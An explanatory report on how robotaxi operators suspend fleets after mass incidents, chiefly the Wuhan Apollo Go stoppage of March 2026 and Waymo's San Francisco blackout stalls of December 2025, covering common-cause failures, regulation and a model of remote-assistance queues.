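# Suspending a robotaxi fleet after a mass incident: how operators decide, how the cars are withdrawn, and what it costs

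## What a robotaxi fleet shares, and what it means to suspend one

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates with no human driver on board, within an approved area and set of conditions. The operator is the company that runs the fleet and is responsible for it. The best-known operator in the United States is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In China, the search company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. General Motors owned another operator, Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023 and never restarted it. A suspension stops a fleet's driverless service, either by the operator's choice or by a regulator's order. It usually follows a mass incident, in which many cars in one fleet fail or obstruct traffic in the same period for a shared reason.

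These fleets are still small by ordinary taxi standards but growing fast. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Waymo says little about where the cars are, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix.

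Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and more than half a million by November (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Data from the California Public Utilities Commission put the state's September total at 1,528,823 rides, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the state's figure and Waymo's November figure are both right, California accounts for up to seven in ten of Waymo's rides, and an order from a California regulator would affect most of the business.

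Apollo Go's size is harder to judge. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Baidu's results, reports that the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. It gives no count of rides or cars. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone that quarter.

### What happens during a ride

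A passenger orders a ride in an app, and the operator's computers assign a nearby car. The car finds its way by comparing a detailed stored map with what its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect around it. Software predicts how other road users will move and continually replans the car's path. This computing happens inside the car because a vehicle at speed cannot wait for an answer over a mobile network. After the drop-off, the car heads for its next passenger, waits, or returns to a depot to charge. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

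The software cannot handle some scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals or a lorry unloading across the lane. The car then slows or stops and requests remote assistance. Remote staff view the scene through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a path, without steering the car moment by moment. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 such stops in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides. That is an average of about 1,760 a day, or 73 an hour. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the work for remote staff grows with the miles driven, with or without passengers.

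### What the cars have in common

Every robotaxi with the same software and the same view of a flooded underpass will do much the same thing, whereas human taxi drivers may well do different things. The driving software is the most widely shared part of a fleet, because an operator generally runs one release, or a few closely related ones, in every city it serves.

Map problems affect fewer cars. If a ramp closed last night, every car in that city has an out-of-date map until the operator sends a correction, but cars elsewhere are unaffected. The correction travels over the data link, the mobile connection between each car and the operator's computers. A car that loses the link may still be able to steer and brake, but it can't receive new rides, map changes or human help, and its designers may have programmed it to stop for that reason alone.

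Many cars share one pool of remote assistance staff, which is large enough for an ordinary busy hour. All the cars in a district may also depend on one or two depots for charging, cleaning and repair, and a power cut or a closed road can put a depot out of use. The whole fleet relies on the city's traffic lights, which robotaxi operators don't control, and a blackout can produce hundreds of dark signals (lights that have lost power) within a second.

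### Why a car in doubt stops

A car that cannot continue its trip must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that is ideally out of traffic. The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. Robotaxis are Level 4, so they must reach this condition without relying on a human. Depending on what still works, the standard allows a car to stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or shoulder, or drive itself back to base.

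Stopping is the default because most of the uncertainty is about what would happen if the car kept moving. A stationary car cannot enter a closed lane or run into someone its sensors have missed. Slowing down also helps, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so braking from 50 to 25 kilometres an hour removes three quarters of it. The car also has no driver to take over while the uncertainty lasts.

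A single car that stops on a city street causes little disruption. Other drivers go around it, a remote assistant responds, and if that fails, a technician comes to retrieve it. Stopping on a freeway is worse, because a car standing in a live lane is itself a serious hazard.

Stopping a hundred cars is less safe than stopping one, even on slow streets, because each stop uses up some of the spare road space and some of the people available to help. Two cars stopped side by side can close a street. The queue behind them can block the next junction and hold up any ambulance caught in it. Requests for assistance also queue, so the hundredth waits behind the other ninety-nine. A fleet can bring a district to a halt even when every car has reached its minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines for a single vehicle.

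### Separate failures and shared ones

Engineers distinguish independent failures, in which each unit breaks for its own reason, from common-cause failures, in which many units fail from the same cause.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on a given evening because of a fault peculiar to that car, such as a dead sensor, the fleet will average 0.1 stalls per evening, or one every ten evenings. Two or more cars will stall on the same evening about once in seven months. The chance of a hundred stalling on the same evening is less than 1 in 10^260, so it will not happen.

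Now suppose that the cars also share a component with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any evening, and that all of them stop when it fails. The whole fleet then stops about once every 2.7 years on average. Over the long run, this fault causes ten times as many stalls as the independent ones (an average of one car per evening, compared with 0.1), but it causes none on 999 evenings out of 1,000. An operator has a 48% chance of running for two full years without the component failing. Two years without a fleet-wide stop is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent, however many miles the cars have driven.

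If the fleet grows to 5,000 cars, the independent faults produce one stall every other evening, which a somewhat larger repair crew can handle. The shared fault happens no more often than before, but it now strands 5,000 cars at once. Waymo plans the same fivefold increase for 2027, but its cars would be spread over many cities, so a local cause such as a blackout would affect only some of them.

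Real faults rarely stop every car. Many need a trigger in the street, so only the cars that encounter it stop. Operators can also install new software in a few cars first, so that a bad release does not reach the whole fleet at once. In both cases, fewer cars fail, but their failures still have a common cause.

### Degrees of withdrawal

An operator's mildest option is to refuse new rides. Cars already carrying passengers finish their trips, or end them early at a safe place if the danger lies ahead on the route. Empty cars can then park at the kerb, which takes them out of traffic quickly but leaves them on public streets, where they occupy space and may need collecting later. Sending them back to their depots clears the streets but requires more driving in the conditions that prompted the withdrawal.

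A suspension can be over within hours, and an operator might order one for a single storm. A longer suspension may be partial, covering only some roads, areas, weather or hours. After demonstrators in Los Angeles burned or smashed at least six Waymo cars in June 2025, the company suspended service downtown (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In November 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued rides on surface streets. Only five of its service areas had offered freeway rides, out of 15 according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) or 13 according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

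A full suspension stops driverless service everywhere the operator or the regulator has the power to stop it. The cars may stay on the road with trained staff behind the wheel, so the operator can keep testing a repair.

The cars in a fleet also share permits. In California an operator needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers for money. Either agency can stop the service, and a regulator can also restrict a permit without withdrawing it. On 11 November 2026 the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* gave the reason as "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and the restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV has no authority outside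 California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. An operator that loses its permit altogether cannot resume service until the regulator grants or restores one.

A freeze on new permits is a weaker measure than any of these because it leaves the existing cars in service. The Chinese government imposed one a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026. According to Gioino, it kept companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities.

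### A recall is not a withdrawal

News reports often confuse suspensions with recalls. In US law, a recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect. The manufacturer notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, and must repair the defect free of charge. An ordinary car with faulty brakes often has to go to a garage for the repair, but the repair for a robotaxi is usually a software update, which the operator installs in cars it already controls. A recall does not in itself require the cars to stop carrying passengers while they await the repair.

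Waymo filed such a recall in June 2026, after its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, but its service continued. Hubbard puts Waymo's rides in California at about 315,000 a week in June, down from a peak of 330,400 in April, and at about 288,000 a week in July and August. ABC7 Chicago's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) described the company as "pulling almost 4,000 of its robotaxis off the roads", but that would have removed practically the entire fleet and ended the service.

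Waymo had paused its freeway service in May, before it filed the recall. The pause and the recall had the same cause and overlapped in time, so they are easy to confuse. But the number of cars in a recall is the number with the defect, and it can run to thousands without any passenger losing a ride.

### The main cases

Most of the evidence on how suspensions work comes from six withdrawals between 2023 and 2026. The Cruise case began with one car rather than a mass incident.

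| Date | Place | Operator | Trigger | Length of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | San Francisco | Cruise | A car dragged a pedestrian | Permanent |
| December 2025 | San Francisco | Waymo | Blackout and dark signals | About a day |
| March 2026 | Wuhan | Apollo Go | Loss of the data link | About four months |
| 2026 | United States | Waymo | Flooded streets | Partial, by area and weather |
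| May 2026 | Freeways in all Waymo's freeway markets | Waymo | Cars in closed work zones | Partial, over two months |
| November 2026 | Freeways in all Waymo's freeway markets | Waymo | Cars in closed work zones and an attempt to pass a police traffic break | Partial, no end date set |

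## Loss of the data link: the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026 and the four-month suspension

Wuhan, in central China, was Apollo Go's largest driverless market when its cars began to stop there on the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) gives the service area as about 3,000 square kilometres, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars. Police received the first calls about cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police officers, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went together to deal with the stopped cars.

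According to FintecDaily, several Apollo Go cars had already stalled in the street in Wuhan and held up traffic in July 2024, and the operator paused service the following month because of a map fault.

The usual figure of about 100 stopped cars comes from one traffic police officer. In a video on the site of The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, the officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). In most accounts, the written police statement mentions only "multiple" cars, but Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, an Associated Press story, attributes a figure of more than 100 to the statement itself. A later Chinese article, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100. Information Age's *System malfunction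 leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reported hundreds, which nothing from the police supports.

If both round numbers are right, about one Wuhan car in ten ended up blocking a road. Many of the rest would have been parked or charging at nine in the evening, so they can't all be counted as having kept driving. Nobody has published how many cars were on the road or how many of those drove on.

### Passengers and the help lines

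How bad the evening was for a passenger depended mostly on where the car stopped. One passenger told the Chinese outlet Red Star News, quoted by FintecDaily, that the car hesitated from the start, turned a corner and did not move again. The screen displayed a message to stay inside with the seat belt on and wait about five minutes for staff. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who said there was a network fault. The passenger then opened the door and walked away.

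Others had stopped on the city's ring roads, elevated expressways without traffic lights, some of them in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. Their doors opened too, but passengers who got out would have had to walk across fast traffic in the dark. A 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name as Luka was about 15 minutes into his trip when his car halted on an expressway, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026). He made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before he reached customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out.

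Lu Guanggu, a passenger on the Third Ring Road, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that the app kept showing the trip as active while no one answered Lu's calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said a "network issue" was the cause. Apollo Go later offered Lu two free rides and two vouchers for 20 yuan each, which Lu thought was too little.

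Accounts of the SOS button conflict. TechNode reported that the buttons failed. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the button repeatedly and was disconnected each time, then needed more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone. But the Red Star passenger got through almost at once, and Lu's SOS call eventually brought a response. Most likely the buttons worked, but there were too few people to answer them. Within minutes, a call centre that can handle a few stranded passengers at a time had to help those in perhaps a hundred cars, as well as customers waiting for cars that would never arrive.

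Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, getting passengers out and towing vehicles away. TechNode reported that the last stranded passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April.

### Crashes, and a police statement of no injuries

The police said that passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was hurt. Press reports describe several crashes. A dashcam video shows an SUV running into the back of an Apollo Go car stopped in the centre lane of a wide highway. According to Carscoops, the SUV's driver said there had been no time to react, and the front of the SUV was badly damaged. Carscoops also mentions at least two other collisions that day. *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (Chivers, 2026), citing *Wired*, likewise reports at least three collisions in total.

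The two accounts are compatible, since a crash can damage a car without hurting anyone. But the police statement, as the press reported it, did not mention the collisions, and readers who saw only "no injuries" would have thought the stoppage had just caused a traffic jam. The police also issued the statement within hours, and neck injuries from rear-end crashes can take a day or more to show. No injuries have been reported since. The entry for the stoppage on the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu still relies on the police statement from that night.

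### What is known about the cause

The police called the stoppage a "system failure" in a preliminary finding and said they were still investigating. The phrase could cover a fault in the driving software, in Baidu's servers or in the network between the two. Carscoops attributes the phrase to Baidu, but it came from the police.

Baidu itself made no public statement. In the cars, however, customers heard the automated message about a network issue and the agent's mention of a network fault. These are some evidence of the cause because they came from the operator during the failure, but they were part of a call-centre script, which staff may have used before anyone knew what had happened.

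Everything more specific comes from the press and outside experts. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a communication breakdown between the cars and the operator's back-end system rather than a failure of the driving software. The analysts TechNode cites were less sure and thought either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms was possible. By July iFeng was stating as fact, without explaining the basis for the claim, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were.

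If that account is right, the failure unfolded roughly as follows. A robotaxi and the operator's servers exchange short messages constantly while the car is in service. When the replies stop, the car cannot directly distinguish a crashed server from a broken network. Brief gaps are normal, in a tunnel for instance, so the software treats the link as lost only when the silence exceeds a set limit. It then starts the routine that takes the car to its minimal risk condition. For many cars in Wuhan, the routine ended with a stop in a live lane with the hazard lights flashing.

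When a car stops because it has lost its connection, remote assistance cannot reach it until the connection returns, so people had to go out to the cars.

The passengers' stories broadly fit this account. Passengers used their own phones to call the police and post videos, so the city's mobile networks had not failed generally. That suggests a fault in Baidu's servers or the particular connection its cars used. But the cars were not completely cut off, since some carried SOS calls and one played a message half an hour in. According to Carscoops, a student told *Wired* that her car stopped four or five times before it halted for good near a junction. A link that kept dropping and returning would explain that better than a single break, but so would other faults, and only Baidu's logs could identify the cause.

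The flashing lights and on-screen instructions suggest that the cars activated an emergency protocol and that the protocol was the problem, although The Next Web wrote that they "did not activate an emergency protocol".

### Stopping in the lane or driving on

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blamed the stoppage on centralised cloud systems, and Chivers made a similar point about centralised control. But the on-board computer drives the car with or without a data link, so if a lost link stopped the Wuhan cars, their designers had chosen that response.

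There are reasonable arguments for having a car stop when it loses its data link. The lost link may be the first sign of a worse problem, such as a failing computer in the car or an intruder in the network, and the software may be unable to tell. If the car keeps driving without a link, the operator can't call it back. Stopping is also simpler and easier to test than changing lanes across heavy traffic to reach an exit.

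But a stationary car on an expressway is also dangerous. A driver doing 80 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 70 metres to stop. That is enough room with a clear view, but not if the van in front swerves round a stopped robotaxi at the last moment and leaves a gap of 30 metres. The danger also lasts as long as the car stands there. A robotaxi continuing at 40 kilometres an hour would cover a kilometre in 90 seconds, perhaps enough to reach an exit or a shoulder, while Luka's car stayed on the expressway for more than an hour.

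Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. At least one of them could, because Lu's car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. Wang does not explain whether a remote assistant sent it there or it moved when its connection was restored, but the car was evidently fit to drive. Carscoops also describes videos of some cars pulled awkwardly to the side, so the cars did not all behave the same way.

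A car that loses its link could check its own sensors and brakes. If they pass, it would take no new rides, slow down and drive to the nearest place out of traffic. Only a car that fails the check would stop where it is. Passengers in Wuhan would still have had to wait, but mostly off the expressway. However, an elevated road may have no shoulder, and a ramp can hold only a limited number of cars.

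The standard that defines the minimal risk condition accepts a stop in the lane, so it does not force this choice. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement that would disqualify some stops. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he wrote about the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or truly reaches a minimal risk condition from one that pauses while it waits for remote help. The argument applies more strongly to Wuhan, where the cars stopped on faster roads.

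The industry had a warning in June 2022, when nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. *Wired*, which reported the stoppage the following month from internal messages, said as many as 20 of the cars jammed downtown streets. Cruise had also lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes that May. Its driverless rides were then a late-night service on city streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour, so a stopped car was mostly a nuisance. In Wuhan in 2026, the same kind of failure left passengers in stopped cars in the middle lanes of an expressway.

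### Four months without service

On 1 April Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that it had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. It is unclear who decided this. iFeng's August report describes the suspension as the company's own decision, but *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2026) attributes the removal of hundreds of cars to the safety review that regulators had called for. They may both be right if the company stopped the service first and the authorities then kept it suspended. Chinese cities do order robotaxi suspensions. The AI Incident Database records that the authorities in Zhuzhou suspended another operator, Hellobike, after one of its cars struck two pedestrians in December 2025.

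Some early reports suggested that the suspension ended almost as soon as it began. Wang wrote that customer service said operations in Wuhan had resumed but declined to give details. TechNode reported a citywide suspension and, in the same sentence, that service was "gradually resuming". As late as 15 July, a Korean newspaper article, *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), described the service as returning in stages after a temporary halt.

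The reports of a quick return were wrong, or at best described something that did not last. Four weeks after the stoppage, Bloomberg's sources said the Wuhan operation was still suspended while local authorities investigated, according to The Standard. On 9 July, a hundred days after the stoppage, iFeng found most of the cars under sun covers in out-of-the-way car parks. Ordinary users could not order a ride again until about the start of August. The claim of a quick return appears to rest on one answer from a customer service line that was telling other people at about the same time that everything had stopped.

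The suspension applied only to Wuhan, and Baidu kept expanding elsewhere. FintecDaily reports that it began road tests in Switzerland in June with PostBus, a bus company, and in London at the end of July with the ride-hailing firms Uber and Freenow. Apollo Go's worldwide city count rose from 26 in Baidu's February results to 28 in its second-quarter results. iFeng reported that the chief scientist of Baidu's autonomous driving group had left, that a new head of product had taken over Apollo Go, and that management now cared more about a positive gross margin than about test mileage and permits. The article mentions these changes alongside the suspension but does not show that one caused the other.

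### The freeze on new permits

The stoppage also had consequences for other companies. At a meeting in April, the central authorities told local governments to carry out self-inspections and tighten their oversight of road tests. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported the national freeze on new permits, which stopped companies from expanding their fleets, starting new pilot projects or entering new cities. Reuters could not verify the report at first, and the ministries did not answer its questions.

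Baidu's shares fell 3.9% on news of the permit freeze, and its rivals' shares fell by less, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The news came four weeks after the cars had stopped. Because Baidu's main business is search, this one-day fall is a poor measure of what the stoppage cost.

The two largest rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, were not involved in the failure and kept their existing services running. Pony.ai told Reuters that it was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going ahead as planned. It did not yet list either Changsha or Hangzhou among its running services, so the freeze should have affected its plans there if it lasted long.

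The rivals' fleets also kept growing despite the ban on adding cars. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported that both had added hundreds of driverless cars during the year. According to its AI-generated digest, Pony.ai had more than 1,700 cars by 24 May, about 250 more than two months earlier, and WeRide had about 1,000 in China by the end of April, about 200 more than in late March. Most of WeRide's increase must have come before the freeze became public. Pony.ai's may include cars that already had permits, or cars it owned but had not yet put into service. A freeze on permits takes time to slow growth because companies already hold approvals when it begins.

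WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued against blanket crackdowns and pointed to aviation as a better model, according to the same digest. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he also had a point, because a software fault at Baidu is not evidence of one at WeRide. However, the companies might well share the design choice of stopping cars when the data link fails, and an industry-wide review was a reasonable way to find out.

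The review finished in late June. On 24 July Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed people, that permits were gradually resuming in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. The freeze therefore lasted about three months, somewhat less than the Wuhan suspension, and other companies could get permits before Apollo Go resumed carrying customers in Wuhan.

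### A national standard for cars that lose contact

While the cars stood idle, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was finishing a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. (A Level 3 system drives itself but can call on a human to take over.) The ministry opened the near-final draft for comment from 17 to 24 June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). According to iFeng's summary, the draft dealt directly with what had reportedly gone wrong in Wuhan. It requires the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own local systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff.

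The ministry published a version of the standard for comment in February, a month before the Wuhan stoppage. The stoppage therefore did not prompt the standard, and can at most have sharpened it.

China published the final version of the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode reported that the final text also covers remote assistance. Before launching a new model, a manufacturer must give regulators safety documents, including the system's architecture and the risks the company has identified, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*.

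How much this rule would have changed in Wuhan depends on how inspectors interpret "reasonable". A car that detects a lost link and stops in its lane has used its own local systems to carry out a strategy. If inspectors accept that, the rule as iFeng reports it changes little. If they expect the car to leave the traffic lanes whenever its sensors and brakes still work, operators will have to write and test that harder manoeuvre. iFeng takes the stricter view, that Apollo Go must prove its cars can deal with a lost network safely. An inspector can test a single car by cutting its connection on a test track, but that would not show how a hundred cars would manage when looking for the same few exits, or how a call centre would cope with a hundred passengers on hold.

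A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading on 25 August. According to FintecDaily, it would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that happen while automated driving is active, and a company that thinks its system was not involved would have to prove it.

### The restart

Apollo Go's cars returned quietly, with residents posting pictures of them on the streets from early July. Some had a safety driver inside, a trained employee ready to take over. On 3 August iFeng relayed a report that customers could order rides again in three districts: the Economic and Technological Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang.

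Service was patchy at first. A Chinese newspaper article reposted by FintecDaily reported that some users in the development zone completed trips normally, while some in Caidian could place orders but waited a long time without any car accepting them. Industry observers quoted in the article saw the restart as a cautious trial on simple suburban roads, away from the business districts and main roads of the centre. This approach is sensible if the worry is another mass stop, since a stranded car does less harm on a quiet road. However, the August service gave little evidence about how the cars would behave on the ring roads.

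On 18 August Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its ordering app. The new text says that the technology is still being tested and verified, and that the company cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong. It lists network failure, communication interruption, hacking and power failure as known risks, and customers accept them by placing an order. The notice does not acknowledge the March stoppage, but it shows that Baidu's lawyers now think passengers should be warned about lost connections.

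An official at Wuhan's transport bureau told the press on 2 April that the authorities would publish their investigation's findings and the corrections they required. In late July, according to Bloomberg, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not published what triggered the failure, what it had repaired or how it had changed the system, and that the company had not answered questions sent on 26 August.

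In November Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). Baidu claims more than 240 million kilometres of fully driverless travel in its second-quarter results. Over that distance, about three rear-end collisions in one evening would barely change the average. An explanation of why the cars stopped on the Third Ring Road in March would be more useful to a passenger deciding whether to take an Apollo Go car there.

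## Too many requests for human help: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The Wuhan cars apparently stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's servers. Three months earlier, Waymo's cars in San Francisco blocked streets while most of them could probably still reach the company's remote staff. So many cars asked for help at once that the staff could not keep up.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars carried passengers through the affected streets for several hours, but around nightfall many stopped at dark signals and stayed there.

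### The check before crossing

California requires drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo designed its cars to do the same. The driving software could handle this manoeuvre. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

The trouble arose because a car sometimes takes the extra step of asking remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing on 30 January that the car then waits at the junction until somebody answers.

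Most requests for remote assistance don't hold a car up in this way. In February 2026 Waymo answered questions from Senator Edward Markey, who published the reply with those of Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and several other companies. Waymo wrote that the car itself resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. A slow answer to one of those requests doesn't delay the car, which has already driven on, but at a dark signal it kept the car standing in the road.

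The check makes sense because a car cannot always tell a dead signal from a working one hidden by low sun or a tall lorry. If the cross traffic has a green light, it will not stop for a robotaxi that treats the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo said it had introduced the check out of caution early in its deployment, and that the check had worked well in smaller outages.

### From noon to nightfall

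Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with them for the next few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to call some cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

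City records show trouble well before 5 p.m. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the commission for itself and the emergency services, reports that at 2:20 p.m. a Waymo car blocked the first fire crew to reach the substation. City dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m. Both accounts may be honest, since a few stuck cars in an afternoon are routine for an operator with a large fleet, and Waymo may not have counted them as notable.

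SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff handling the emergency had little time to record incidents.

The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. People may have taken a while to report a blocked street. A suspension also doesn't immediately end the cars' requests for human help. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and any car still driving, with or without a passenger, could meet more dark traffic signals.

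It is less clear why the requests rose so sharply at five. At a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, blamed the scale of the blackout and the cars' cautious approach to dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. The sun had also set a few minutes before five. Darkness makes an unlit junction harder to see, both for the car and for a person looking through its cameras, but Waymo does not give it as a cause in its filing.

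### Did 1,500 cars stall?

Waymo reported more than 1,500 stops during the blackout in its filing. Several accounts mistakenly give this as the number of stalled robotaxis, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of the March hearing.

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A car that stalled at three junctions counts three times. In that time 829 Waymo cars drove in the area, an average of 1.9 stops per car. Waymo has not published how many of the 829 cars stalled.

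At a commission conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many robotaxis had stalled or to give a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company disclosed both three weeks later.

The total overstates the dark-signal problem in one respect, because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, at a crowded merge or behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. But the total leaves out every stop of less than two minutes, and a car standing at a busy junction for 100 seconds can hold up a lot of traffic.

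During the blackout, Waymo's cars in part of San Francisco averaged 145 stops an hour. If both figures follow the commission's definition, that is about twice the average for Waymo's entire California fleet in the third quarter of 2026, which was about 73 an hour.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company knew of 62 such retrievals, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

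SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic. The 1,593 stops would add up to 53 hours if each lasted two minutes, and 531 hours if each lasted 20. The city knows where its own 42 reported incidents happened and how long a few of them lasted, including one that held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. But according to SFMTA, the city cannot see the length or location of the 1,593 stops, because Waymo claims confidentiality for its detailed reports to the commission.

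### How the queue grows

A simple model shows how a fleet can cope with a blackout for hours and then stall. Suppose *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c* each minute. While *a* is smaller than *c*, a car may wait briefly when several requests happen to arrive together, but the queue soon clears. Once *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by the difference every minute, reaching (*a* − *c*)*t* after *t* minutes.

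Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every 5 minutes, and each asks staff for confirmation at one signal in ten. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Together, the cars reach 160 dark signals a minute and send 16 requests. Twenty staff who take 90 seconds per request can answer 13.3 a minute, so the backlog grows by about 2.7 cars a minute. After an hour, 160 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 12 minutes.

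The overload in this example is only 20%. Four more staff would have been just enough to prevent it, as would software that made the cars request help at one signal in 12 instead of one in 10. Close to the limit, a small change in the traffic or in the time per answer determines whether a queue forms, which could explain why Waymo's cars got through the afternoon but not the evening.

The formula overstates the backlog because it uses a constant rate of requests. A car waiting for an answer isn't driving up to new signals, so it sends no new requests. In the example, each moving car sends one request every 50 minutes on average. If *W* cars are waiting, the remaining 800 − *W* send (800 − *W*)/50 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this rate equals the 13.3 requests a minute that the staff can answer, at *W* = 133. After the first hour about 93 cars are waiting, and the wait eventually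 levels off at 10 minutes.

Put differently, twenty staff can keep 667 cars moving, and any cars beyond that number add to the queue. A bigger fleet in the same blackout, with the same staff, gives these results:

| Cars in the blackout | Requests a minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | No lasting queue | Short |
| 800 | 16 | 133 | 10 minutes |
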